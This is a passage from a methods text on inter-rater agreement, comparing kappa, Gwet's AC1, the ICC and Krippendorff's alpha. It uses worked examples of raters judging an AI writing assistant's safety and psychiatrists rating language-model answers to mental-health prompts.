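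Many researchers nevertheless call this result the kappa paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 for some checks because one rater had given every case the same label. Kappa is then zero however often the other rater agrees, because the observed agreement equals the expected agreement. The exception is when both raters give every case the same label, which makes kappa 0 divided by 0 and therefore undefined. The geospatial study reports a kappa of 0.00 for a feature on which its raters agreed in all 14 cases. Perfect agreement can only give 1 or an undefined result, so that zero probably comes from a software convention.

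### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a coefficient that avoids the paradox. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement. With two labels, where p is the average share of units that the raters call unsafe, the formula is:

expected agreement for AC1 = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For the first set of answers, this gives an expected agreement of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93. AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, whereas kappa's approaches 1 as raters give nearly all answers the same label.

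In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues for AC1 by distinguishing textbook cases, which raters decide on their merits, from hard ones, where they may guess. Kappa calculates chance agreement as if the raters might have guessed every time. If 90 of the 100 answers are harmless holiday emails, two raters who call them all safe are not agreeing by luck, and Gwet objects to discounting their agreement as if they were. AC1 aims to discount agreement only on the hard cases. In principle, it excludes the units on which raters agree by pure chance and measures the share of the remaining units on which they can be expected to agree.

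In simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues, cited by Menzner and Leidner, AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when there were two labels and more than two raters. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in videos, uses AC1 because its raters judged most cases acceptable, and reports an AC1 of 0.879 and a percent agreement of 91%.

Nobody knows which cases were hard, so the formula has to estimate their share. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain how it does this in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. The formula assumes that raters choose either label with equal probability on hard cases and so agree on half of them. It then estimates the share of hard cases as 4 × p × (1 − p), on the reasoning that a balanced mix of labels may be a sign of guessing. For the first set, the estimate is 19%, and half of that is the 0.095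 above. For the second set, the estimate is all 100 answers, simply because half of them are unsafe. A set of fifty obviously harmless emails and fifty obvious threats would also be estimated as 100% hard.

Vach and Gerke also point out that 2 × p × (1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As one label becomes more common, expected disagreement falls and AC1 rises, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. Two raters who each label a random 5% of answers unsafe, without reading them, will agree on 90.5% of the answers, for an AC1 of about 0.90 and a kappa of 0. If each rater labels five of 100 answers unsafe and they never choose the same one, AC1 is still 0.89.

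That last case seems decisive for a safety evaluation, where the unsafe answers are the ones that matter. In the first table, the raters agreed on only two of the eight answers that at least one of them called unsafe, yet AC1 is 0.93. A high AC1 is easier to defend when much of the job is confirming that something is absent, as in Menzner and Leidner's example of engineers who go through a list of possible defects in an aircraft and rightly leave nearly every box empty.

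Much of the argument disappears if a study reports agreement for each label:

agreement on a label = 2 × units to which both raters give it / total times the two raters use it

For the first set of answers, this is 2 × 92 / 190 = 97% for "safe" and 2 × 2 / 10 = 40% for "unsafe". For the second, it is 94% for both labels. These values show that the raters were careful overall and that a single "unsafe" label in the first set is weak evidence. Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. They also advise choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that researchers can't pick whichever gives the best result. *Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two language models labelled research papers, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label. The verbal categories designed for kappa aren't suitable for interpreting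 AC1, which is usually higher for the same ratings.

### The intraclass correlation

The three raters who score the quality of the assistant's texts from 1 to 7 will often be a point apart, and counting only exact matches would ignore that a 5 is closer to a 6 than to a 1. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences takes these distances into account, as does the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is more common in psychology and medicine. The ICC is the share of the variance in scores that is due to real differences between the texts, like the reliability ratio in classical test theory. Researchers can also use it to separate consistent differences in strictness between raters from the rest of the error.

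If the developers only need the raters to rank the texts alike, they can ignore differences in strictness. If they need the scores themselves to match, those differences count as error:

consistency = var(texts) / (var(texts) + var(residual))

absolute agreement = var(texts) / (var(texts) + var(raters) + var(residual))

These formulas give the reliability of a single rater's scores. For the mean of k raters' scores, var(raters) and var(residual) are each divided by k. For the consistency coefficient, this is equivalent to the Spearman–Brown formula.

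Suppose the variance is 1.0 between texts, 0.3 between raters and 0.5 for the residual. The same ratings then have four different ICCs:

| | One rater | Mean of three raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67 | 1.0 / 1.17 = 0.86 |
| Absolute agreement | 1.0 / 1.8 = 0.56 | 1.0 / 1.27 = 0.79 |

A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.86" leaves readers unable to tell whether one rater's scores would be good enough.

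The choice between consistency and absolute agreement should depend on how the developers will use the scores. If the same three raters score every text from both versions of the assistant, a strict rater lowers both averages equally, so consistency is enough for comparing the versions. If the developers plan to release every text that scores at least 5, they need absolute agreement, because a rater's strictness affects which texts pass. They also need it if they divide the texts among the raters, because a version whose texts happen to go to the strictest rater will look worse.

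Whether to report the reliability of a single rater or of the raters' mean depends on how the final scores are produced. If three raters score every text and the analysis uses their average, the figure for the mean is correct. Often, though, several raters score a small shared sample and then one person scores each of the remaining texts. Those remaining scores have the reliability of a single rater, 0.56 here, even though the developers could report 0.79 from the shared sample.

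Statistical software usually asks for a form such as ICC(2,1), in a notation that James traces to Shrout and Fleiss. The second number is 1 for a single rater and k for the mean of k raters. The first describes the design:

- ICC(1) is for studies in which each text has a different random set of raters. Strictness is then impossible to separate from other error, so it counts as error.
- ICC(2) is for studies in which the same raters score every text and stand for a larger population of possible raters. It measures absolute agreement.
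- ICC(3) is for studies in which the same raters score every text and no other raters are of interest. It measures consistency.

If the developers want to know what would happen with new raters, they will usually want ICC(2).

Numerical scores have a problem similar to that of rare labels, because reliability falls when nearly every text gets the same score. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which used ratings from two people to test a system for extracting legal reasoning, found that weighted kappa could vary widely and even turn negative where one score dominated. Ordinary correlation was also affected, though less. On a measure with well-spread values, the same two people had a linearly weighted kappa of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.86. Where scores bunch together, the study treats AC2, Gwet's extension of AC1 to ordered ratings, as the better measure. Like AC1, however, AC2 can be high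 even when the ratings are unrelated.

### Correlation is not agreement

Researchers sometimes report an ordinary correlation between raters as if it measured agreement. In this example, rater B always gives two points more than rater A:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The correlation is 1.0, although the raters never give a text the same score. With a pass mark of 5, rater A would release one text and rater B would release three. The ICC for consistency is also 1.0, because a constant difference between raters doesn't affect it, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.56.

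Correlation is also unaffected by differences in how widely raters spread their scores. If rater A gives three texts 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is again 1.0. This time even the ICC for consistency falls, to 0.60, because the difference between their scores changes from text to text. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's also miss differences in spread, since they use only the order of the texts.

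James treats correlations as measures of association, not of reliability in the strict sense. They are useful when only the order matters, for example in checking whether two raters would rank ten systems alike. Emotion researchers often compare two sets of scores with the concordance correlation coefficient, which also penalizes differences in average and spread.

### Matching the coefficient to the data

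| Data | Suitable coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Unordered labels, two raters, nothing missing | Cohen's kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if the result should apply to other raters |
| Unordered labels, three or more ratings for every unit | Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered ratings | Weighted kappa for two raters, or Krippendorff's alpha with a distance for ranks |
| Numerical scores | ICC, or Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences |
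| Any of these with missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha, or for numerical scores an ICC from a model that allows gaps |
| One label much more common than the others | Any suitable coefficient from the rows above, with agreement on each label |
| Passages whose start and end the coders choose | Overlap measures such as F1, or gamma, which also corrects for chance |

The last row applies to interviews if the two researchers each decide where a passage about "loss of own voice" begins and ends. F1 scores one researcher's passages against the other's, which are taken as correct. Gamma finds the best alignment of the two sets, then counts differences in both position and code.

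### Confidence intervals

All these coefficients come from a sample of units, and a different sample would give a different value. The most widely applicable way to estimate how different is the bootstrap. For the first set of safe and unsafe answers, it works like this:

1. Draw 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep both raters' labels for each answer together.
2. Calculate the coefficient for this new set.
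3. Repeat the first two steps about 2,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

For the first set, the interval for kappa runs from about −0.04 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with anything from no reliability to fairly good reliability. The interval is this wide because kappa depends heavily on the two answers that both raters called unsafe, and about 13% of the resamples contain neither. The balanced set has the same number of answers and the same percent agreement, but its interval is roughly 0.78 to 0.96.

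AC1's interval for the first set is about 0.87 to 0.98. It is much narrower than kappa's because AC1 depends mainly on the 92 easy agreements. The narrow interval does not show whether the raters can recognize an unsafe answer.

With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, kappa's interval would narrow to about 0.24 to 0.49. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule that each label should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. If each rater calls 5% of answers unsafe, both will call the same answer unsafe by chance about once in every 400 answers, so the rule requires 2,000 answers. The developers could instead select extra answers that look unsafe. This would show with fewer answers whether the raters can tell safe answers from unsafe ones, but the resulting kappa would apply to the enriched sample and probably be too high for the assistant's ordinary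 output.

Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units*, recommends a different bootstrap for his coefficient. It resamples pairs of ratings instead of whole units and keeps the expected disagreement fixed because he considers it generally more stable. That assumption looks doubtful when labels are rare. In the first set of answers, for example, the expected disagreement depends on just ten "unsafe" labels. The usual method can also give wide intervals. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports an interval of 0.459 to 1.000 around a value of 0.743, the same value Krippendorff obtained for his 12 units with unordered labels.

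Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that a widely used formula for the standard error of Fleiss' kappa is invalid for confidence intervals. Programs including SPSS had adopted this formula.

By resampling units, researchers can estimate how the result might change with other answers, but not with other raters. The units also need to be independent. When several answers come from one conversation, researchers should resample whole conversations, because otherwise the confidence interval will usually be too narrow.

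A p-value is a poor substitute for a confidence interval because it normally tests only whether agreement is better than chance, which raters who have read the instructions should achieve easily. The developers need to know how far the agreement might fall short of perfect.

### What to report

James recommends that papers give a confidence interval with the coefficient and describe the rater design, missing ratings and label frequencies. Papers should also state the exact version of the coefficient, such as the distance used for Krippendorff's alpha or the form of the ICC, because different versions can give different values. They should report the number of raters and units, how many units had more than one rating, and whether the same people rated all of them. If only 50 of 2,000 answers have more than one rating, the confidence interval should be based on those 50.

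The paper should also report whether the raters worked independently and whether agreement was calculated before any discussion. Raters who discuss their differences can reach almost complete agreement, but this is weak evidence of how closely two new raters would agree using the same instructions. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports agreement from before its two raters settled their differences, and uses the settled labels to test its models. This is sound practice because settled labels can be a better standard for testing, even though they can't show how reliable the original ratings were.

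Reports of agreement should also mention any changes to the raters' instructions. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) had raters label texts in four rounds and refined the rules after studying disagreements in earlier rounds. Across all rounds, the raters agreed exactly on whether stigma was present in 66% of cases, with an AC1 of 0.40. A pooled figure mixes several versions of the rules, so it may understate how well the final version works. The paper also gives the results of each round, which lets readers check this.

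A full report for the writing assistant takes only a few lines: "Two raters independently labelled the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe, using fixed instructions, and we calculated agreement before they discussed any answer. Each rater labelled 5% of the answers unsafe. They agreed on 94% of answers. Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels was 0.37 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.74, from 2,000 resamples of answers). Agreement was 97% for 'safe' and 40% for 'unsafe'."

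## What high or low agreement shows

The developers' safety labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, which counts as "fair" agreement on one popular scale but is low enough to justify discarding the labels on another. The people who proposed these scales made more modest claims about them than many later users do.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, divided the range of kappa into six bands, from "poor" below 0 to "almost perfect" above 0.80. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients in New Orleans, which gives kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Both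 values fall in the "fair" band, even though the neurologists disagreed about most of the patients. The bands still became popular, and by 2019 Google Scholar listed roughly 46,000 citations of the paper, according to McDonald and colleagues.

Krippendorff set a higher standard for his own coefficient. In a passage that McDonald and colleagues quote, he wrote that it is "customary" to require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the "lowest conceivable limit" where tentative conclusions are acceptable. For the ICC, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, use a third scale, by Domenic Cicchetti. The three scales often give different verdicts on the same number:

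| Value | Landis and Koch, for kappa | Krippendorff, for Krippendorff's alpha | Cicchetti, for the ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 | Fair | Too low | Poor |
| 0.50 | Moderate | Too low | Fair |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Too low | Good |
| 0.70 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only | Good |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Meets the customary minimum | Excellent |

A handbook chapter from AgreeStat defends the Landis and Koch scale on the grounds that long-time users of kappa have found it useful. A shared vocabulary saves time but also lets researchers choose a flattering word. Eleven of the papers that McDonald and colleagues reviewed described their agreement with phrases such as "substantial", "satisfactory" or "fair to good". One team presented a kappa of 0.54 as a sign that its codebook left room for subjectivity.

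### Why one cut-off cannot serve every use

What counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for, as the University of York's page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. Ratings can be good enough to compare two versions of an assistant but too unreliable for decisions about single texts. Suppose the quality of the assistant's texts and a single rater's random error each have a variance of 1.0, so that reliability is 0.50. If the developers rate 500 texts from each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2 × 2.0 / 500), or 0.09 points, so a true improvement of 0.3 points would stand out clearly. But if they use the same ratings to release every text that scores at least 5, a text whose true score is 4.5 will pass about 31% of the time.

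Instead of using a general cut-off, developers could calculate the reliability they need from the error they can tolerate. If they want a rater's typical error to be at most half a point, the error variance must be at most 0.25. With a true variance of 1.0, this requires a reliability of at least 1.0 / 1.25, or 0.80. In a batch of similar texts with a true variance of 0.25, the same error limit requires a reliability of only 0.50.

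Measured agreement also depends on how the calculation defines the distance between ratings. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, from sure loser to likely winner. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the ratings as ordered, which is high enough for tentative conclusions, but 0.48 when it treated them as unordered labels, which is too low even for those.

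Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether agreement meets a cut-off. The 95% interval around 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80, so the ratings would satisfy a minimum of 0.70 but almost certainly fail one of 0.80. Researchers following *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, the manual for the coding software ATLAS.ti, therefore choose a minimum of 0.667, 0.800 or 0.900 before looking up how much material they need to code.

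McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers publish a target level of agreement, and a reason for it, before the analysis. Researchers still have to judge what the target should be, but they can't lower it after seeing the result.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Low agreement has several possible causes, and a coefficient doesn't distinguish between them. Jafari and colleagues calculated agreement and also interviewed their raters to investigate the causes. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or compulsions, varying the severity of the symptoms and how openly the user mentioned them. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts.

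Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 answers on eight factors, using a five-point scale with a written description of each point. They did not know which model had written which answer. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences. The results were poor on every factor:

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
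| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

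The ICCs measure absolute agreement, so differences in how strictly the psychiatrists rate lower them. For boundaries, the rating of how clearly an answer acknowledges the model's limitations, only about 9% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised the figure to 22%.

Jafari and colleagues interpret all four negative values of Krippendorff's alpha as systematic disagreement worse than chance. The confidence intervals support this only for boundaries (−0.244 to −0.160), since the other three include zero. Krippendorff lists both sampling error and systematic disagreement as sources of negative values.

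Krippendorff's alpha is negative for boundaries mainly because the psychiatrists differed so much in strictness, not because they ranked the answers in opposite orders. The ICC is slightly positive, so on average their ratings rose and fell together a little. Suppose one rater gives ten texts a 4 each and another gives the same ten a 2 each. The two ratings for each text are always two points apart, whereas two ratings drawn from the whole dataset are often equal. With squared distances, observed disagreement is 4 and expected disagreement is 2.1, so alpha is −0.90, although neither rater has ranked any text above another.

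The real ratings were close to this pattern. Psychiatrist A's ratings for boundaries averaged 3.82 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.13. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, or 92%. Jafari and colleagues add that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but this is barely more than the 92% we would expect if the two ratings were unrelated.

Disagreement also varied with the subject, though less than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract ranks suicide and self-harm highest for disagreement, but in the detailed results, answers that might reinforce hallucinations rank slightly higher. Ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD. The 95% interval for this 0.14-point difference is 0.02 to 0.26, so the difference is probably real but may be very small.

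### What the psychiatrists said

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and passed most answers that could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the user close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed that users' cultures and circumstances differ in ways a model can't detect.

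The interviews explain the boundary ratings well. Psychiatrist C gave high marks only when an answer reminded users that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised at how few did. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists applied different clinical frameworks, each coherent and defensible, and that more calibration would not have removed the disagreement.

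That conclusion is convincing for boundaries but less secure elsewhere. The researchers searched the interviews for explanations of disagreements they had already found, and people can usually give good reasons for their habits. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement would have appeared between two ratings by the same person. The evidence on harm is also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues state in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. It is therefore unclear whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, was the most or the least worried of the three psychiatrists.

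C's rule for boundaries is also easy to write down. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether an AI must always identify itself could still agree on whether a particular answer had done so. The researchers could therefore split the factor into two questions:

1. Does the answer remind the user that it comes from an AI and not a professional?
2. Does an answer to this user need such a reminder?

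Clear instructions should produce high agreement on the first question. Answers to the second would still show the disagreement about values, in a form readers could recognize.

### What an average of such ratings means

An average rating can estimate how a group of psychiatrists would rate an answer, provided the panel represents the group. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because the result matches no psychiatrist's judgement. For example, if A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither of them chose. That alone doesn't make the average useless. No family has 2.4 members, but an average family size of 2.4 is still useful.

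A panel of three is a weak basis for that estimate. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability of the average score to 0.80 would take ten psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries. Even a precise average from 42 psychiatrists could fall between two groups with opposing views, where nobody's score lies. Reporting how many psychiatrists gave each score would show such a split.

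With a panel this small, the choice of members can affect the scores more than the quality of the answers does. Replacing C with a second psychiatrist as lenient as A would raise the average score for boundaries by 1.69 / 3, or 0.56 points, with the same answers. C would have almost no influence on how the answers rank, however, because C gives nearly every answer a 2, which lowers all the averages about equally.

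Other ways of combining the ratings favour other views. If developers released only answers that no psychiatrist scored below 3 for boundaries, C's scores alone would block at least 92% of answers. If developers went by the majority, A and B could overrule C every time. Jafari and colleagues are right to call this a policy choice. Strict rules could drive away people who have no other help, while lenient ones could lead users to rely on a model in a crisis. The researchers recommend that experts declare their approach before rating, that datasets keep each expert's ratings, and that contested cases go to human review. Developers of a service with a clear purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits that purpose.

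### Disagreement as error

Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether ratings reflect properties of the material that other people could agree on, or only the idiosyncrasies of the raters. On this view, both random and systematic disagreement count as unreliability. If a new team with the same instructions would produce different labels, readers can't tell what the labels describe, and any conclusion drawn from them is in doubt.

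The remedy for low agreement is to clarify the instructions, train the raters and test agreement again. This works well when raters disagree because they have read the question differently. If one of the assistant's raters marks down informal emails and another doesn't, an instruction to ignore formality may resolve the disagreement.

Even those who hold this view see limits to training. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that agreement becomes misleadingly high when coders are close acquaintances, discuss how to read the instructions, settle doubts by consensus or receive thorough but undocumented training. The coders then share an understanding that a new team could not get from the published instructions. Jafari and colleagues similarly worry that agreement after longer calibration sessions might measure how well a group conforms. The two sides differ on what to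 do when well-instructed, independent raters still disagree.

### Disagreement as information

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, argue that researchers in language generation should expect some disagreement among raters and keep it. They reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 that evaluated generated text with human raters. Only 24 (18%) reported agreement, and 16 of those appeared in the last three years of that period. Agreement was generally low, averaging 0.62 in the five papers that used Krippendorff's alpha, 0.53 in the five that used Fleiss' kappa, and 0.40 in the four that used Cohen's kappa. By Krippendorff's standard, researchers would have to discard most of these ratings.

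Amidei and colleagues argue that the problem is the standard for agreement. Readers bring different knowledge and expectations to a text, so two people can hold different and equally valid opinions of how fluent or useful it is. A system that has to communicate with many kinds of reader should not learn from ratings in which training the raters has erased those differences. In their pilot study, some disagreement remained even after they revised the guidelines several times.

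A later example shows why the cause of a disagreement matters. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Amidei (2021) imagines two people reading a biography that gives the musician Frank Zappa's dates as 21 December 1940 to 4 December 1993. They must decide whether the text clearly answers the question "Did Frank Vincent Zappa die when he was 53 years old?" One says it does. The other says it doesn't, perhaps because the reader has to know what the dates mean and subtract, or because of an arithmetic mistake. The first reason is a different view of what "clearly" means, which Amidei calls genuine disagreement, and the second is carelessness. Both lead to the same answer, so they lower the coefficient by the same amount.

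Amidei and colleagues propose reporting a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient, to show whether raters who give different scores still follow a common pattern. In one dataset, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, too low by Krippendorff's standard, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

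As Amidei and colleagues acknowledge, Krippendorff had objected to using correlations in this way long before, because scores can correlate perfectly without ever matching. But Hayes and Krippendorff accept measures of consistency for describing the reliability of scores averaged across raters, which is often what researchers need when comparing systems. The two positions are therefore closer than the title *Agreement is overrated* suggests.

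The correlation of 0.98 also owes something to the choice of coefficient. Amidei and colleagues used Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which ignores every pair of texts that either rater scored equally:

gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (pairs in the same order + pairs in opposite orders)

They chose gamma because their data had many ties, and they acknowledge that it tends to run higher than other correlations. This effect can be extreme with two labels. In the first set of safety labels, the two raters agreed on only two of the eight answers that either called unsafe. Gamma is still 175 / 193, or 0.91, because 92 × 2 = 184 pairs are in the same order and only 3 × 3 = 9 are in opposite orders. If one rater calls five answers unsafe and another calls those five and 15 more unsafe, gamma is a perfect 1.0.

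Fleiss' kappa probably made agreement on the image descriptions look worse than it was, because it counts a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 1 and a 4. A coefficient for ordered ratings might have greatly narrowed the gap between 0.52 and 0.98. The dataset still supports the claim that raters can differ in strictness but agree on which texts are better. It is weaker evidence that ratings with low agreement are generally sound.

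Other work gives better reasons to think that some disagreement is informative. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreements often came from real ambiguity in the sentences. They also cite the DICES dataset of safety ratings, in which raters' demographics predicted disagreement. If raters from one group regularly find an answer offensive and raters from another don't, an average won't show which users the assistant is likely to offend. But predictable disagreement isn't always worth keeping, because raters who work too fast may also disagree with others in a predictable way.

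How to treat disagreement between raters depends on what the developers asked. Whether an email contains the wrong meeting time has a correct answer, so a rater who misses the error is mistaken, not offering a second perspective. But if the question is whether the email sounds friendly, differences between readers are part of the result. In either case, keeping the individual ratings takes almost no effort and lets other researchers analyse them differently. High agreement also needs interpreting, because raters can agree on a wrong reading of the construct.

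### Interview coding and the demand for a coefficient

Qualitative researchers have argued longest over this, because many of them do not regard their codes as measurements. McDonald and colleagues randomly sampled 650 papers published between 2016 and 2018 at two HCI conferences, CHI and CSCW. Qualitative analysis was a main method in 261 of them, and 251 of those described how the researchers had done it. According to the abstract, about one in nine qualitative papers reported agreement statistics. The detailed counts are 32 of the 251, which is closer to one in eight, and 16 of the 179 papers with interviews, or one in eleven. Just over half of the 251 gave no coefficient but reported how the researchers reached agreement, how many people did the analysis, or both. Only a third did none of these.

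Use of an agreement coefficient varied with the method, roughly as one would hope. Ten of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook included one, compared with none of the 13 whose researchers called their work ethnographic. More surprisingly, six of the 44 papers that mentioned grounded theory also included one. In grounded theory, codes are interim steps towards a theory that researchers keep revising, and the method's founders didn't ask for agreement statistics in their texts.

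McDonald and colleagues recommend calculating an agreement coefficient when several people code separate parts of a dataset, when they apply codes fixed in advance, or when the findings depend on how often a code occurs. They followed this advice in their own review. Before dividing up the papers, two of them independently decided which of 70 papers to include and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. Researchers who are still developing codes can also use a coefficient to find the ones people understand differently.

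They consider agreement coefficients unnecessary for simple coding, such as whether a paper mentions a method, and they calculated none for most of their own counts. But they go too far in saying that yes-or-no coding likely needs only one coder. Rating an answer as safe or unsafe is yes-or-no coding, and the two raters in the earlier example agreed on few of the unsafe answers.

Demanding agreement can also do harm. McDonald and colleagues warn that it can make researchers less sensitive to nuance and push out minority perspectives, especially in feminist or participatory research that aims to question existing categories. In the writing assistant study, two coders might struggle to agree on "loss of own voice". They could raise their kappa by replacing it with "says that the text sounded wrong", which is easier to recognize but no longer records that participants felt they had lost their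 own voice. Requiring agreement in every study also penalizes researchers who work alone and can't pay a second coder.

Some authors reject the measurement standard. *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (2024) argues that measurement can't establish the validity of a qualitative study, because it is unrelated to the social relationships through which researchers produced the knowledge. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) proposes that readers check an analysis by looking at the talk itself, which requires only a command of the language. This is a real check, but readers usually see only the extracts that the analyst chose, which can show that a user complained about losing a personal style but not how many users did.

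The best argument for a coefficient is about claims of that second kind. Suppose both of the developers' researchers report that twelve of the twenty users complained of losing their own voice, but they mean different users:

| | Coder B: complained | Coder B: did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coder A: complained | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Coder A: did not | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

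They agree on 14 users (70%). Expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.48, or 0.375. Comparing only the totals, which match, would have missed the six disagreements. These would matter if the developers asked whether experienced writers complained more often than beginners. If the researchers claim only that some users felt this loss, and describe the forms it took, a few well-chosen quotations are better evidence than any kappa.

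*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Reflexive thematic analysis relies on the researcher's interpretation, so agreement between coders is the wrong criterion, and researchers show rigour through the depth of their analysis and a record of how they reached it. In codebook studies, they should report agreement. Jafari and colleagues used agreement coefficients for the ratings and reflexive thematic analysis for the interviews. *Reflective Computing* (2026) reports a careful codebook study. The second coder had no part in developing the codes, worked from a fixed codebook and received the systems in shuffled order. The agreement figures come only from the first round of independent coding.

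Researchers sometimes mix the two approaches. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed 919 publications that cite the 2019 article by McDonald and colleagues and closely read a subsample from CHI and CSCW. They found recurring cases in which researchers who had committed to interpretation still tried to meet expectations about coding, agreement and validation. The analysis can't measure how common this is in HCI as a whole, because it includes only publications that cite an article about agreement statistics.

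McDonald and Seberger also criticize statements in which researchers describe their own identity and background, one of the usual substitutes for a coefficient. Such statements can become as routine as an unexplained kappa. McDonald and Seberger propose that researchers instead trace how they arrived at an interpretation, which they call generative reflexivity. For the code "loss of own voice", researchers could describe which interview first suggested it, which later interviews changed its meaning, and which users' accounts did not fit it.

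## Internal consistency of questionnaires

To check the internal consistency of a questionnaire, researchers test whether users who answer one item on usefulness favourably tend to answer the other usefulness items favourably too. The usual coefficient for this is Cronbach's alpha. The sixty users of the writing assistant need not agree with each other, because each describes a personal experience. Someone who writes fifty emails a day may rightly find the assistant more useful than someone who writes two.

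### Cronbach's alpha

A user's score on a scale is normally the sum or average of that user's answers. For a scale of k items, the formula is:

Cronbach's alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose the usefulness scale has four items, such as "The assistant saves me time", and the answers to each have a variance of 1.2. The item variances add up to 4.8. If the answers to the four items were unrelated, the total score would have a variance of 4.8, and Cronbach's alpha would be 0. If each user gave the same answer to all four items, the total score would have a variance of 4² × 1.2 = 19.2, and alpha would be 1. If the actual variance of the total score is 10.8, alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4.8 / 10.8), or 0.74.

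If the items have equal variances, Cronbach's alpha equals the result of the Spearman–Brown formula with r set to the average correlation between pairs of items. In the example, that average is 0.42, which again gives an alpha of 0.74.

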